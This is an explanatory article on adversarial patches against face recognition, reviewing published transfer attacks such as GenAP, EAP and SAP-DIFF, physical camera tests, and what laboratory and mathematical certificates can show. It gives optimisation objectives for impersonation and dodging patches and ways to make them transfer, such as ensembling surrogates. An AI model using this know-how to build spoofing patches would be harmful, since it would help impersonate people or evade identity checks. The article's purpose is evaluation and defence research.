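# Certifying face recognition against adversarial patches when the attacker has no access to the model

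## Face recognition, adversarial patches and two kinds of certificate

Face recognition software compares a camera picture of a face with one or more stored pictures to decide who the person is, or whether they are who they claim to be. People use it to unlock phones and approve payments, and border authorities use it to check travellers. The software makes the comparison with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples.

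For more than a decade, researchers have studied patterns computed to change the output of networks of this kind. Such a pattern can work even if it means nothing to a person looking at it. It is called an adversarial patch when it is placed on a face, as a sticker, a pair of printed spectacle frames or a picture on a phone screen. The wearer may pass for somebody else or go unrecognised.

Buyers and regulators of face recognition systems have reason to want independent confirmation that a product withstands adversarial patches. This is hard to confirm for patches that an attacker computed on other models, without access to the product, because nobody can list them in advance. Whether anyone can still certify resistance to them depends on some details of how the system reaches its decision.

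### From picture to score

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the usual steps. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the face until they sit at standard coordinates. In one experiment cited in the survey, alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors.

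A second network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Training pulls the embeddings of two photos of one person together and pushes those of different people apart. What remains is arithmetic. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$, most systems compute the cosine similarity

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher the more nearly the two lists point in the same direction. Some researchers use the squared distance between embeddings of length one instead. That distance equals $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so it ranks pairs of faces identically.

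*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) separates two uses of the score: verification, which compares one face with one claimed identity, and identification, which compares one face with a whole gallery and picks the most similar entry. A phone does verification, while a camera that looks for anyone on a list does identification. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a US government study of recognition at airports, writes the rate of false identifications as a function of the number of people enrolled and the threshold. As a rough example of the effect of list size, if each comparison with a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, then a search through 10,000 strangers produces at least one false match with probability $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about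 63%.

### What the threshold fixes

In verification, the system accepts a claim if the similarity reaches a threshold. Two photos of one person never give the same embedding, because light, pose and sensor noise differ, so the system rejects some genuine users. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that fail, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that succeed. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but increases the FNMR.

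The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025) sets the current US federal rules for logging in with a face. It requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, with one fixed threshold for all of them, and recommends an FNMR under 5%. Operators usually prioritize a low FMR, since a genuine user who is rejected can try again.

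Suppose a tester measures a face recognition system at two thresholds, and an attacker then tries to log in to a stranger's account. The attacker's face has a similarity to the stranger's of 0.12 without a patch and 0.46 with a patch on the forehead.

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Bare attacker (0.12) | Patched attacker (0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 in 10,000 | 3% | rejected | accepted |
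| 0.50 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | rejected | rejected |

At a threshold of 0.40, the system meets both of NIST's figures but lets the attacker in. At 0.50 it stops this patch but turns away three times as many genuine users, and a better patch might reach 0.52. The FMR doesn't measure this risk because NIST defines it for what the standards call a zero-effort impostor, someone who presents their own face and makes no attempt to resemble the victim. A system can therefore have a very low FMR and a very high attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal at a stated threshold.

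### Patches, faint noise and ordinary spoofs

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write a patched image as

$$x^{adv} = (1-M)\cdot x + M \cdot p$$

Here $x$ is the original photo, $p$ is the pattern, and $M$ is a mask with the value 1 where the patch is and 0 everywhere else. The attacker may choose any pixel values inside the patch but cannot change the rest of the photo. An optimisation program searches for the $p$ that moves the similarity score furthest in the direction the attacker wants.

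Much of the older research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a network) studies $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is noise spread over every pixel and too faint for a person to notice. Such noise suits an attacker who can edit the digital file, but it is of little use in front of a camera. A printer and a lens would not reproduce it, and, as Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker can change their own face but not the background behind it. A patch covers only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. The change is visible, but it may look like nothing more than an odd pair of glasses.

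A patch also differs from an ordinary spoof, in which someone holds up a photo of the victim, replays a video or wears a mask. A spoof copies the victim's appearance, whereas a patch need not look like the victim, and most of the face behind it is live and genuine. The literature has not settled how to classify patches. Kilany and Mahfouz count eyeglasses among the spoof attacks and reserve the word "adversarial" for imperceptible noise, while Wang and colleagues treat adversarial glasses as a standard example of a physical adversarial attack. The standards for biometric testing use a broader term, presentation attack, which covers any attack made in front of the camera, including a worn patch. Systems look for such attacks with presentation attack detection (PAD), which NIST requires for face login. Testing is needed to establish whether a PAD module tuned to photos and masks detects a patterned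 sticker on a real face.

Recorded fraud against face recognition has so far used ordinary methods. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. A New Jersey man later used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the same service in a US$2.5 million unemployment fraud. Neither account mentions a patch. This is only weak evidence that patches are not yet common in fraud, because a successful impersonation may look like any other login in the logs.

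An attacker may attempt impersonation, which means being matched with a chosen other person, or dodging, which means avoiding a match with one's own record. Xiao and colleagues express both with one formula, changing only the sign to maximise the distance between two embeddings for dodging or minimise it for impersonation. Impersonation can give an attacker access to accounts and buildings, while dodging can defeat a watchlist. Xiao and colleagues note that dodging can also protect people from excessive surveillance. Impersonation is generally harder because the patch has to move the face's embedding close to one particular person's, while a dodging patch only has to move it away from the wearer's own.

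### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including the network's parameters. They can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel in the patch to raise or lower the similarity, and follow it step by step. Few criminals will ever have this access, but the setting is still worth studying because, as NIST notes, it shows how a system performs against the worst case.

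An attacker who can only query the system can submit images and see the output. If the system returns a score, they can estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only "match" or "no match", they can still follow the boundary between the two answers by trial and error. Recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries, according to NIST's taxonomy.

Take away the queries as well and what remains is the transfer attack. The attacker computes the patch on a surrogate, a model they do have, and hopes that it also works on the target. It often does, at least to some degree, apparently because networks trained for the same task draw partly overlapping boundaries. (Terms vary here. Many authors say "black-box" for the query-based attack and the transfer attack alike, and some train their surrogate on the target's own answers. In what follows a transfer attack involves no prior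 queries to the target.)

This last situation is the realistic one for closed commercial products, because the vendor does not publish the network and the operator limits the number of tries. NIST allows no more than five consecutive failed attempts at a biometric login, or ten if the system has PAD. After that, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try, and after 50 failures, or 100 with PAD, it must disable the biometric. An attack that needs several hundred queries would exceed these limits, and it is even less practical if each query means printing a new patch and standing in front of a camera. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, had no gradients and very few queries when they attacked a commercial face recognition camera. They computed their patches on three published models and showed them to the camera on a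 phone screen. In many of the trials, the camera failed to recognise an enrolled user.

The limits on failed attempts protect only the account, so an attacker who can buy the same camera may query their own copy for as long as they like. Under NIST's rules, a face counts only together with a physical device such as the user's phone, so a patch alone would not be enough to log in. But no limit on attempts can stop an attacker from preparing a transfer attack, because all the computing happens elsewhere. The operator sees nothing until the attacker turns up with a finished patch.

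### The ArcFace patches of 2019

An early experiment illustrates these quantities on a real face. In *On adversarial patches*, Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) attacked one of the best public recognition networks of the time, trained with the ArcFace method. They had full access because anyone could download the network, and two of them acted as the attackers.

They began by printing a chessboard the size of the future patch, fixing it to the forehead or to a pair of glasses, and photographing the face at several angles. The corners of the squares showed how a flat print tilts and bends when someone wears it. The program used this to paste a candidate pattern into the photos roughly as it would look when worn. It then aligned the face, computed its embedding, and adjusted the pattern to bring that embedding closer to the target's, repeating the process for up to 10,000 rounds. A penalty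 on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels kept the pattern smooth enough for a camera to capture. The patches were grey because printers distort colour. Both were conspicuous, with the glasses measuring 16.5 by 6.4 cm and the forehead sticker 14 by 5 cm.

| Condition | Similarity to the wearer's own record | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.65 to 0.70 | below 0.30 |
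| Eyeglasses, pasted into new photos by computer | 0.317 | 0.451 |
| Eyeglasses, printed and worn | 0.305 | 0.363 |
| Forehead, pasted into new photos by computer | 0.273 | 0.421 |
| Forehead, printed and worn | 0.323 | 0.391 |

With either patch on, the network rated the wearer as more similar to the target than to their own record. That counts as a successful impersonation in an identification system that returns the closest entry. Whether it would succeed in verification is unclear, because Pautov and colleagues state no threshold. Both printed patches would pass on average at a threshold of 0.35, but neither would at the 0.40 used in the invented system above. The patches had a larger effect on the wearer's similarity to their own record, which they roughly halved, so they look more convincing as dodging than as impersonation.

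The evidence is also limited. The printed glasses appeared in five test photos and the forehead sticker in three. The gaps between the two columns (0.058 and 0.068) are not large relative to the standard errors of 0.021 to 0.035. A third patch, for the nose, did not transfer to the physical world at all.

The more telling result is that the glasses became less effective with each step away from the conditions of the optimisation. They reached a similarity to the target of 0.648 on the photos used to compute them, 0.451 on new photos and 0.363 in print. All three figures come from the network for which the researchers had computed the patch, whereas a transfer attack adds one more step, to a different network.

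### Two kinds of certificate

The word "certificate" has two meanings in this field, and they have little in common.

A laboratory certificate is a statement by an independent body that a product passed a defined set of tests. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, runs two certification programmes for biometric products, and its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) contains test procedures common to both. Testers present attack objects to the complete product, including its camera and spoofing checks, and count how many it accepts.

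A mathematical certificate is a proof about a single decision. Write $F(x)$ for the system's decision on an image $x$, and $A(x)$ for the set of all images that an attacker could make out of $x$ under some stated limit. The certificate says that

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x)$$

For patches, $A(x)$ might contain every image with a square of up to 20 by 20 pixels painted over, at any position and with any content. In colour, a 20 by 20 square holds 1,200 values of 256 levels each, which makes about $10^{2890}$ patterns for one position alone. These are too many to test individually, so the proof has to cover all of them at once. NIST describes established techniques for this kind of proof. One of them, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most frequent answer. Its standard guarantee holds for only some of the images in a test set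 and covers only small changes to the image as a whole, which excludes unrestricted patches. Formal verification, which analyses the network's arithmetic directly, takes a great deal of computation for large networks.

If the proof behind a mathematical certificate holds for every pattern in the square, it also covers patches there that nobody has made yet, whether the attacker has full access to the model or none. It does not cover a patch of 21 by 21 pixels, or a pair of glasses if the proof assumed a square. It also applies only to a digital image and a network, not to the camera or the rest of the product.

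The laboratory certificate covers the product, but it rests on a sample. If 300 independent attempts with one kind of patch all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that this kind succeeds less than about 1% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This calculation assumes that future attempts will resemble those in the test, and an attacker has every reason to make them different. Defences in general have fared badly against attacks designed specifically for them. NIST describes how Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to get past ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and colleagues later used them to defeat thirteen more defences.

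For transfer attacks, the laboratory also has to choose the surrogate models and the method of computing the patch. Strictly, a pass means only that patches made that way failed. Whether the result applies to other patches depends on how much the choice of surrogates and method matters.

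## A patch built without access to the target: the 2021 generative-model attack

Experiments suggest that the choice of surrogate and method matters a great deal. Some of the most detailed are by Xiao and colleagues, who in 2021 attacked face recognition networks without access to the models or the ability to query them. Most earlier patch attacks had assumed one or the other. A few researchers had tried their patches on unseen models, but with methods not designed for that.

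### What the attacker can compute

Let $f$ be the network inside the target system and $g$ the surrogate. To impersonate a victim, the attacker solves

$$\min_{p}\ \| g(x^{adv}) - g(x_t) \|^2$$

Here $x^{adv}$ is the patched photo defined earlier, made from the attacker's photo $x$, the pattern $p$ and the mask $M$. The photo $x_t$ shows the victim. The expression is the squared distance between the two faces as the surrogate measures it. For dodging, $x_t$ is another photo of the attacker, and the expression changes sign.

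The impersonation succeeds if

$$\cos(f(x^{adv}), f(x_t)) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the target system's threshold. The network $f$ appears in this condition but nowhere in the objective. The attacker optimises one quantity and depends on another, and the calculation gives no indication of how far apart the two are.

Xiao and colleagues measured that gap with three public networks, FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace. Each served in turn as the surrogate, with the other two as unseen targets. The researchers also tested the patches on the commercial face comparison services of Face++ and Aliyun, which return a similarity score for two photos. From each of two public photo collections, LFW and the higher-quality CelebA-HQ, they took 400 pairs of different people for impersonation and 400 pairs of photos of the same person for dodging. Most patches were shaped like an eyeglass frame. Apart from a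 small test with printed frames, the team added the patches to the photos digitally, so the results apply to the networks, not to complete products with a camera and PAD.

### Why a freely optimised patch overfits

Even a narrow frame contains many pixels, and the optimiser can change each of them separately. Two networks trained to tell faces apart will both react to a heavier eyebrow, but each also reacts to pixel patterns that have almost no effect on the other. An optimiser that works only with $g$ makes whichever change raises the similarity on $g$ fastest, whether or not $f$ reacts to it. The patch therefore overfits to $g$, in the same way that a statistical model can fit its training data well and new data badly.

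In the earlier invented example, the attacker has a similarity of 0.12 to the victim on both networks. Suppose the attacker computes a patch that adds 0.20 through features that both networks use and 0.35 through peculiarities of the surrogate. The similarity rises to 0.67 on the surrogate but only to 0.32 on the target, which is below a threshold of 0.40. A patch that adds 0.33 through shared features and 0.10 through peculiarities of the surrogate would score lower on the surrogate, at 0.55, but would pass on the target, at 0.45.

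Xiao and colleagues found two symptoms of overfitting in patches optimised pixel by pixel. One was that success on the unseen networks first rose and then fell as they relaxed the cap on how far each pixel could move from its starting value, even though a looser cap still allows every patch that a tighter one does.

The other symptom was that the starting image mattered. Patches computed on ArcFace from the attacker's own face fooled CosFace in 36.75% of the CelebA-HQ pairs, while patches that started from the victim's face did so in 49.75%. Both fooled ArcFace every time, so testing on the surrogate alone would not have revealed the difference. The comparison is slightly confounded, because the cap keeps a patch close to its starting image. But without the cap, a search from the attacker's face could in principle have reached the better patches, and it did worse than with the cap.

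### Why face-like patches transfer better

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, which they named GenAP, is to take the pattern from an image generator. A generator $h$ is a network that turns a list of numbers $s$, its latent vector, into a picture. After training on photos of faces, it produces pictures of people who do not exist. The attacker now searches over $s$ and leaves the individual pixels to the generator:

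$$\min_{s}\ \| g\big((1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot h(s)\big) - g(x_t) \|^2$$

The mask keeps only the eyeglass region of the generated face. The patch can vary in eye colour or eyebrow thickness, but it tends to remain part of a face. Any network that distinguishes people has to respond to such features, so the researchers expected the surrogate and the target to react to them similarly.

They tested this expectation by exchanging the generator. The table gives impersonation rates on the CelebA-HQ pairs, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

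| Source of the pattern | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace (unseen) | FaceNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 26.25% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Generator trained on cars | 98.50% | 9.50% | 10.75% |
| ProGAN, an older face generator | 67.50% | 23.75% | 21.25% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% |

A car generator, like a face generator, restricts the patch to a limited family of images. Its patches fooled ArcFace almost every time but rarely worked on the other two networks. Restriction alone therefore does not explain the transfer, which seems to depend on face-like content. The optimiser must also be able to steer the face generator. With ProGAN, the attack often failed even on the surrogate.

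The identification results are more direct evidence for the overfitting account. Pixel patches that started from the victim's face scored 93.75% on the surrogate, ArcFace, compared with 86.25% for GenAP. On the unseen CosFace, they scored 25.75%, compared with 34.25% for GenAP. As in the invented example, the patches that scored lower on the surrogate did better on the target.

### How often the attack worked

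The main results for impersonation on CelebA-HQ, again with ArcFace as the surrogate, are these:

| Content of the eyeglass region | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own features, pasted in without optimisation | 47.25% | 37.00% | 30.00% | 24.25% | 9.00% |
| Pixel patch, started from the attacker's face | 100% | 36.75% | 27.25% | 19.00% | 6.50% |
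| Pixel patch, started from the victim's face | 100% | 49.75% | 34.25% | 25.25% | 7.50% |
| GenAP | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% | 34.25% | 17.00% |

The row for pasting is a control, in which the patch is a cut-out of the victim's eye region. The pixel patch that started from the attacker's face did slightly worse than this cut-out on every unseen system. GenAP did clearly better than the cut-out, and Xiao and colleagues conclude from this that it does more than reproduce the victim's features.

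The paper's figures support that conclusion for only two of the three surrogates. With FaceNet as the surrogate, GenAP succeeded less often than pasting against all four unseen systems in the CelebA-HQ test. Against ArcFace, GenAP patches computed on FaceNet succeeded in 27.5% of pairs, while those computed on CosFace succeeded in 65.75% of the same pairs.

GenAP's success rate also varied with the dataset, the shape of the patch and the task. On LFW, its success rate from ArcFace to CosFace was 50% rather than 58.25%. A respirator-shaped patch reached 48.5% on CelebA-HQ. In identification, with a gallery of 400 people that included the attacker, the success rate was the 34.25% already mentioned.

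Dodging worked far more often. GenAP patches computed on ArcFace prevented a match in 61% of the CelebA-HQ pairs on CosFace, 93.75% on FaceNet, 79.75% on Face++ and 99% on Aliyun. The dodging tests had no pasting control, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the optimisation and how much from covering the wearer's eyes with somebody else's.

All of these rates are hard to relate to a real login because of how Xiao and colleagues chose the thresholds. For each public network, they used the threshold with the highest accuracy on 6,000 LFW pairs, half of them showing different people. They don't report an FMR. All three networks were more than 99% accurate, so each made fewer than 60 errors, and its FMR on those pairs could have been anywhere from zero to just under 2%. The 3,000 pairs of different people are also too few to confirm the FMR of 1 in 10,000 that NIST requires. If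 the thresholds were looser than NIST's requirement allows, meeting it would lower the impersonation rates and raise the dodging rates.

### EAP, SAP-DIFF and the work of 2026

Later attacks have much higher reported success rates. *EAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) computed impersonation patches on one surrogate, without a face generator, and tested them on 16 other network designs. To reduce overfitting, it randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the patched face in every round and works at several resolutions, so a pattern that depends on one exact alignment of pixels helps little. Mean success was 91.22% on CelebA-HQ and 90.76% on LFW, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. A version of the 2021 pixel patch reached 60.46% and 62.64% in the same test.

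The 91% is not directly comparable with GenAP's 58%. Liu and colleagues compared their attack with the pixel patch, not with GenAP. Their patch was an eye mask that started as a cut-out of the victim's face, and the cut-out alone succeeded in 39.24% of cases. The 16 targets also came from the same collection of pre-trained models as the surrogate and were trained with the same loss, which may make transfer easier than it would be to an unrelated product.

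In another test with different surrogates, Liu and colleagues moved the patch to other regions. The success rate on unseen networks ranged from 37.4% to 60.8% for a respirator and from 4.4% to 23.6% for glasses. They describe the choice of region as critical.

For five commercial services, including Face++, the same team reports only the average confidence that two photos show the same person. On Face++, their best patches averaged 75.94 out of 100, compared with 66.21 for pasting the victim's features. Without a threshold, readers can't tell from these averages how many attackers would have got in.

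*SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker query the target. It generates the patch with a diffusion model, which forms an image by removing noise step by step, and adjusts the patch according to the target's output. The paper reports success rates of 93.2% to 98% against the same three public networks as in 2021, with an average of 11 to 54 queries. An older query-based attack in its comparison used 507 to 653 queries and succeeded in 43% to 63% of cases.

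The average of 54 queries is below the 100 failed attempts that NIST's rules allow before a face login with PAD must be disabled. But each query has to return the target's full embedding, which a login screen does not show. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be applied directly to services that return only a confidence score. Their published algorithm also follows the gradient of a loss that contains the target's embedding, and they do not explain how to get that gradient from queries. If it came from the network itself, the attack would be white-box and the query count would mean little.

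The same paper's comparison with GenAP has a different problem, which is that the GenAP rates cannot come from a fresh run on the paper's own 500 pairs. Wang and colleagues list GenAP at 65.75%, 58.25% and 53.25% on CelebA-HQ, exactly matching the best results published in 2021. A rate of 65.75% would require 328.75 of the 500 pairs, which is not a whole number.

| | Xiao and colleagues (GenAP) | Liu and colleagues (EAP) | Wang and colleagues (SAP-DIFF) |
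|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | none | none | queries that return embeddings |
| Pairs per collection | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Threshold | highest accuracy on LFW | FMR of 1 in 1,000 | highest accuracy on LFW |
| Main patch region | eyeglass frame | eye mask | face mask |
| Impersonation of CelebA-HQ victims on public networks | 24.5% to 65.75% | 85.2% to 99.8% | 96.4% to 97.6% |

Comparisons within one of these papers are mostly sound where the researchers ran the competing attacks on the same pairs, but comparisons across the columns are not. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a 2026 review, similarly warns that comparisons between different categories of attack are potentially misleading.

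The transfer attacks *DiffAttack* (2026) and *Adv-TGD* (2026) compute impersonations on several surrogates and test them on a network left out of the optimisation. Both alter the whole face in a digital photo, which nobody can wear as a patch, so they do not show which patch method is strongest. *Adv-TGD* also includes a useful baseline that the 2021 tables lack. Photos with no attack already counted as successful impersonations in 0.8% to 13.6% of cases, depending on the network and the photo collection.

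*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports a 27% success rate for impersonation with patches on CelebA-HQ, but in a retrieval task, which again differs from verification. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, still describes transfer to unknown commercial systems without querying them as a central challenge.

### A measured rate is a lower bound

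In the 2021 dodging tests on Face++, with ArcFace as the surrogate, the simplest pixel method failed on all 400 CelebA-HQ pairs. By the earlier calculation, a tester could be 95% confident that this kind of patch succeeds less than about 0.75% of the time ($0.9925^{400} \approx 0.05$). A more elaborate pixel method succeeded on 16.25% of the same pairs, and GenAP on 79.75%. The service, the surrogate, the patch region and the people in the photos were the same in all three tests.

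The tester's figure would have been correct for the first method, and a larger sample would only have made it more precise. In general,

$$\text{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a'} \text{ASR}(a') \;\le\; V$$

Here $\text{ASR}(a)$ is the attack success rate of the tested method $a$, including its surrogates, $a'$ ranges over all methods that an attacker without access might use, and $V$ is the share of pairs for which any pattern in the patch region would work. All three terms refer to the same pairs, threshold and target. A test measures the left term, but a buyer would like to know the middle one.

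Adding surrogates is one way to raise the rate. An attacker with $N$ surrogates $g_1, \dots, g_N$ can minimise the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-\cos\big(g_i(x^{adv}),\, g_i(x_t)\big)\Big]$$

When a patch is optimised against several networks at once, a peculiarity of one network contributes only a fraction of the total, so the optimiser is more likely to use features that all of them share. Wang and colleagues tried this when they adapted their method into a transfer attack on commercial services. Patches computed on FaceNet alone succeeded in 3.5% of cases on Face++, 0% on Aliyun and 6% on iFLYTEK. With FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace together, the rates were 75.5%, 5.5% and 19.5%.

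The three services looked about equally safe in the first test but differed widely in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that Face++ uses an architecture similar to one of their surrogates, though its provider has not published the network. The 3.5% on Face++ turned out not to be an upper limit, and neither is the 5.5% on Aliyun. GenAP had already reached 20% on Aliyun in 2021 using a single surrogate, CosFace, though with different pairs and a different patch region.

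In ordinary image classification, too, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) found that every attack it compared succeeded more often as the number of surrogates grew. It is less clear which surrogates a tester should add. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by how well they withstood white-box attacks and concluded that a surrogate's robustness does not predict how well attacks built on it transfer. *Defense That Attacks: How Robust Models Become Better Attackers* (2025) takes the opposite view.

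A patch can also succeed more often on an unseen model than on its surrogate. In the camera tests of *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), a dodging patch optimised on ArcFace worked more often on the unseen FaceNet than on ArcFace.

These lower bounds hold only under the conditions of each test, so a high attack success rate in digital tests does not prove that a complete product is vulnerable.

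White-box attacks can show how far a measured transfer rate could rise. With full access to ArcFace, Xiao and colleagues found a working eyeglass pattern for each of the 400 impersonation pairs from CelebA-HQ, so $V$ is 100% for that network and threshold. Their best transfer attack succeeded on 65.75% of the same pairs. The best possible attack without access would therefore succeed on between 65.75% and 100% of them, and the experiment cannot narrow that range.

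## Printed patches, phone screens and reflected faces: tests with real cameras

A patch that works on an unseen network must still reach it through a camera. The attacker prints or displays the pattern, and the camera records it under the available light while the wearer moves. Software then finds the face, resizes and aligns it, and may check it for spoofing. Each of these steps can weaken the pattern, and the attacker controls few of them.

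Most researchers test only part of this chain. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues covers 40 papers on physical attacks. It cites 26 for laboratory tests, in which researchers photograph the wearer and pass the photo to a public model or an online service. It cites only four for tests on complete products, such as a locked phone.

### Paint, light and pose

A pattern loses detail when it is printed. Wang and colleagues point to the printer's resolution and to the material, since paper and silk hold ink differently. Photographing the print causes further losses, which depend on the camera's resolution, the lighting, the viewing angle and the distance.

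Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, measured how much these losses matter for dodging. They computed patterns of coloured stripes and chevrons, used an image generator to add them to 92 existing photos, and then painted the most promising patterns on the faces of 20 volunteers. The table gives the average share of same-person comparisons that ten public networks still got right.

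| Pattern | Edited photos | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | over 99% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best optimised pattern | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The best pattern defeated about 74% of comparisons in photos edited with an image generator but only 20% on real faces. A cruder simulation, which overlaid the flat pattern on the photo, gave nearly the same result as the generator, so both digital tests greatly overstated how well the pattern worked on real faces.

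The paint is probably not the only reason for the 20% figure. The team took all 1,120 photos over two days under consistent light, with every photo of a given person on the same day, which made the volunteers easy to recognise. The pattern lowered their similarity scores, but often not below the threshold. Several volunteers found that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that the phones use a stricter threshold, in which case the 20% would understate the effect on such a product.

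Impersonation also works less well in front of a real camera. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) reports that the success rate of impersonation with stickers fell by 50% on average from digital to physical tests, with 3,300 physical tests for each target network. An older eyeglass attack worked digitally but failed in front of the camera. Unexpectedly, the stickers hardly ever fooled ArcFace when the wearer looked straight at the camera, so testing only frontal faces would have made ArcFace look safer than it was.

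There is less evidence on the effect of the camera sensor. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that shines coloured light on a printed photo of a face. The attack defeated recognition in about 75% to 95% of cases with either an iPhone or an Android phone, at distances under 60 cm and angles within 60 degrees. But coloured light changes the whole face at once, and a patch with fine detail may depend more on the camera.

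### The choice of face detector

An attacker computes a pattern on a cropped face, but the target system may crop the face differently. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. They gave the attacker and the target the same ArcFace network and varied only the preprocessing. They tested seven public face detectors, four resizing methods and three existing dodging attacks on 3,000 photos of 300 people.

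The attacks succeeded on 99% to 100% of the photos when both sides used the same detector. The table shows how LowKey, one of these attacks, performed when the detectors differed.

| Attacker's detector | Target uses MTCNN | Target uses OpenCV | Target uses Dlib | Target uses CenterFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
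| CenterFace | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% |

An attacker who used OpenCV lost little effectiveness against any target, while one who used CenterFace succeeded on only 22% of the photos when the target used OpenCV. Croft and colleagues found that ArcFace relies on different parts of the face in different crops, which would explain why a pattern computed for one crop works less well in another. But the amount of overlap between two crops explained only a small part of the loss.

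The target's resizing method made almost no difference, but the attacker's may matter more than the paper concludes. When the researchers computed one of the attacks, MIM, with nearest-neighbour resizing, the crudest method, the altered photos kept a similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 to the originals, so the attack had almost no effect against any target. With the other three methods, the similarity was below zero. The paper does not discuss this result.

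An attack can also disturb the detector by accident. In the main experiment, Croft and colleagues reused the face boxes found on the clean photos. When they ran the MTCNN detector again on the altered photos, the boxes shifted slightly, and the average similarity after LowKey rose from −0.58 to −0.30. This weakened the attack, even though the attacker and the target used the same detector.

An attacker who expects a mismatch can prepare for it. Croft and colleagues recomputed the attacks over crops from five detectors and several resizing methods at once, which raised LowKey's success against a target that used OpenCV from 66% to 90%.

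These figures come from faint noise spread over whole image files, and nobody has shown that patches lose as much of their success. The thresholds were also loose, with an FMR of 5%, and the losses might be smaller at a stricter threshold such as NIST's. Even so, a tester with an exact copy of the target's network but the wrong detector could measure a 22% success rate for an attack that reaches 100% with the right detector.

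The effect of alignment remains largely unmeasured. Croft and colleagues used already aligned photos and left alignment for later research. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, the 2025 paper on the forehead patch that did better on FaceNet than on its surrogate, offers indirect evidence that position matters. Removing the patch's lower edge, near the eyebrows, almost eliminated its effect, while trimming the top made little difference. The researchers did not test a patch worn slightly crooked.

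### A printed patch on ten people

The forehead patch is called GaP (Gaussian Patch) after the soft grey blobs that make it up. The researchers optimised it using similarity scores from roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries to ArcFace. This makes GaP a query-based attack on ArcFace and a transfer attack on FaceNet.

Ten volunteers wore the printed patch in 60-second videos, one indoors and one in daylight. They walked towards the camera and moved their heads by up to 15 degrees. The researchers added ten reference photos of each volunteer to a public photo collection and counted the video frames in which a network misidentified the wearer. The table gives the results with the LFW collection, together with the earlier tests on image files.

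| Test | ArcFace (surrogate) | FaceNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle, in files | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Strip of another person's forehead, in files | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| GaP, in files | 80.7% | 86.4% |
| GaP, worn indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| GaP, worn outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |

On ArcFace, GaP's success rate was 15 to 17 percentage points lower on camera than in digital files. On FaceNet, it appears to have been 6 to 10 points higher. There is no obvious reason printing would improve a patch, so the two tests probably measured different things. In the digital test, an attack succeeded if the similarity between two photos of the same person fell below a threshold. In the video test, the model seems to have looked for the wearer's closest match among everyone in the collection. Misidentification rates were higher with CelebA, which has about 200,000 photos compared with LFW's 13,000,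 at 67% to 72% on ArcFace and over 99% on FaceNet.

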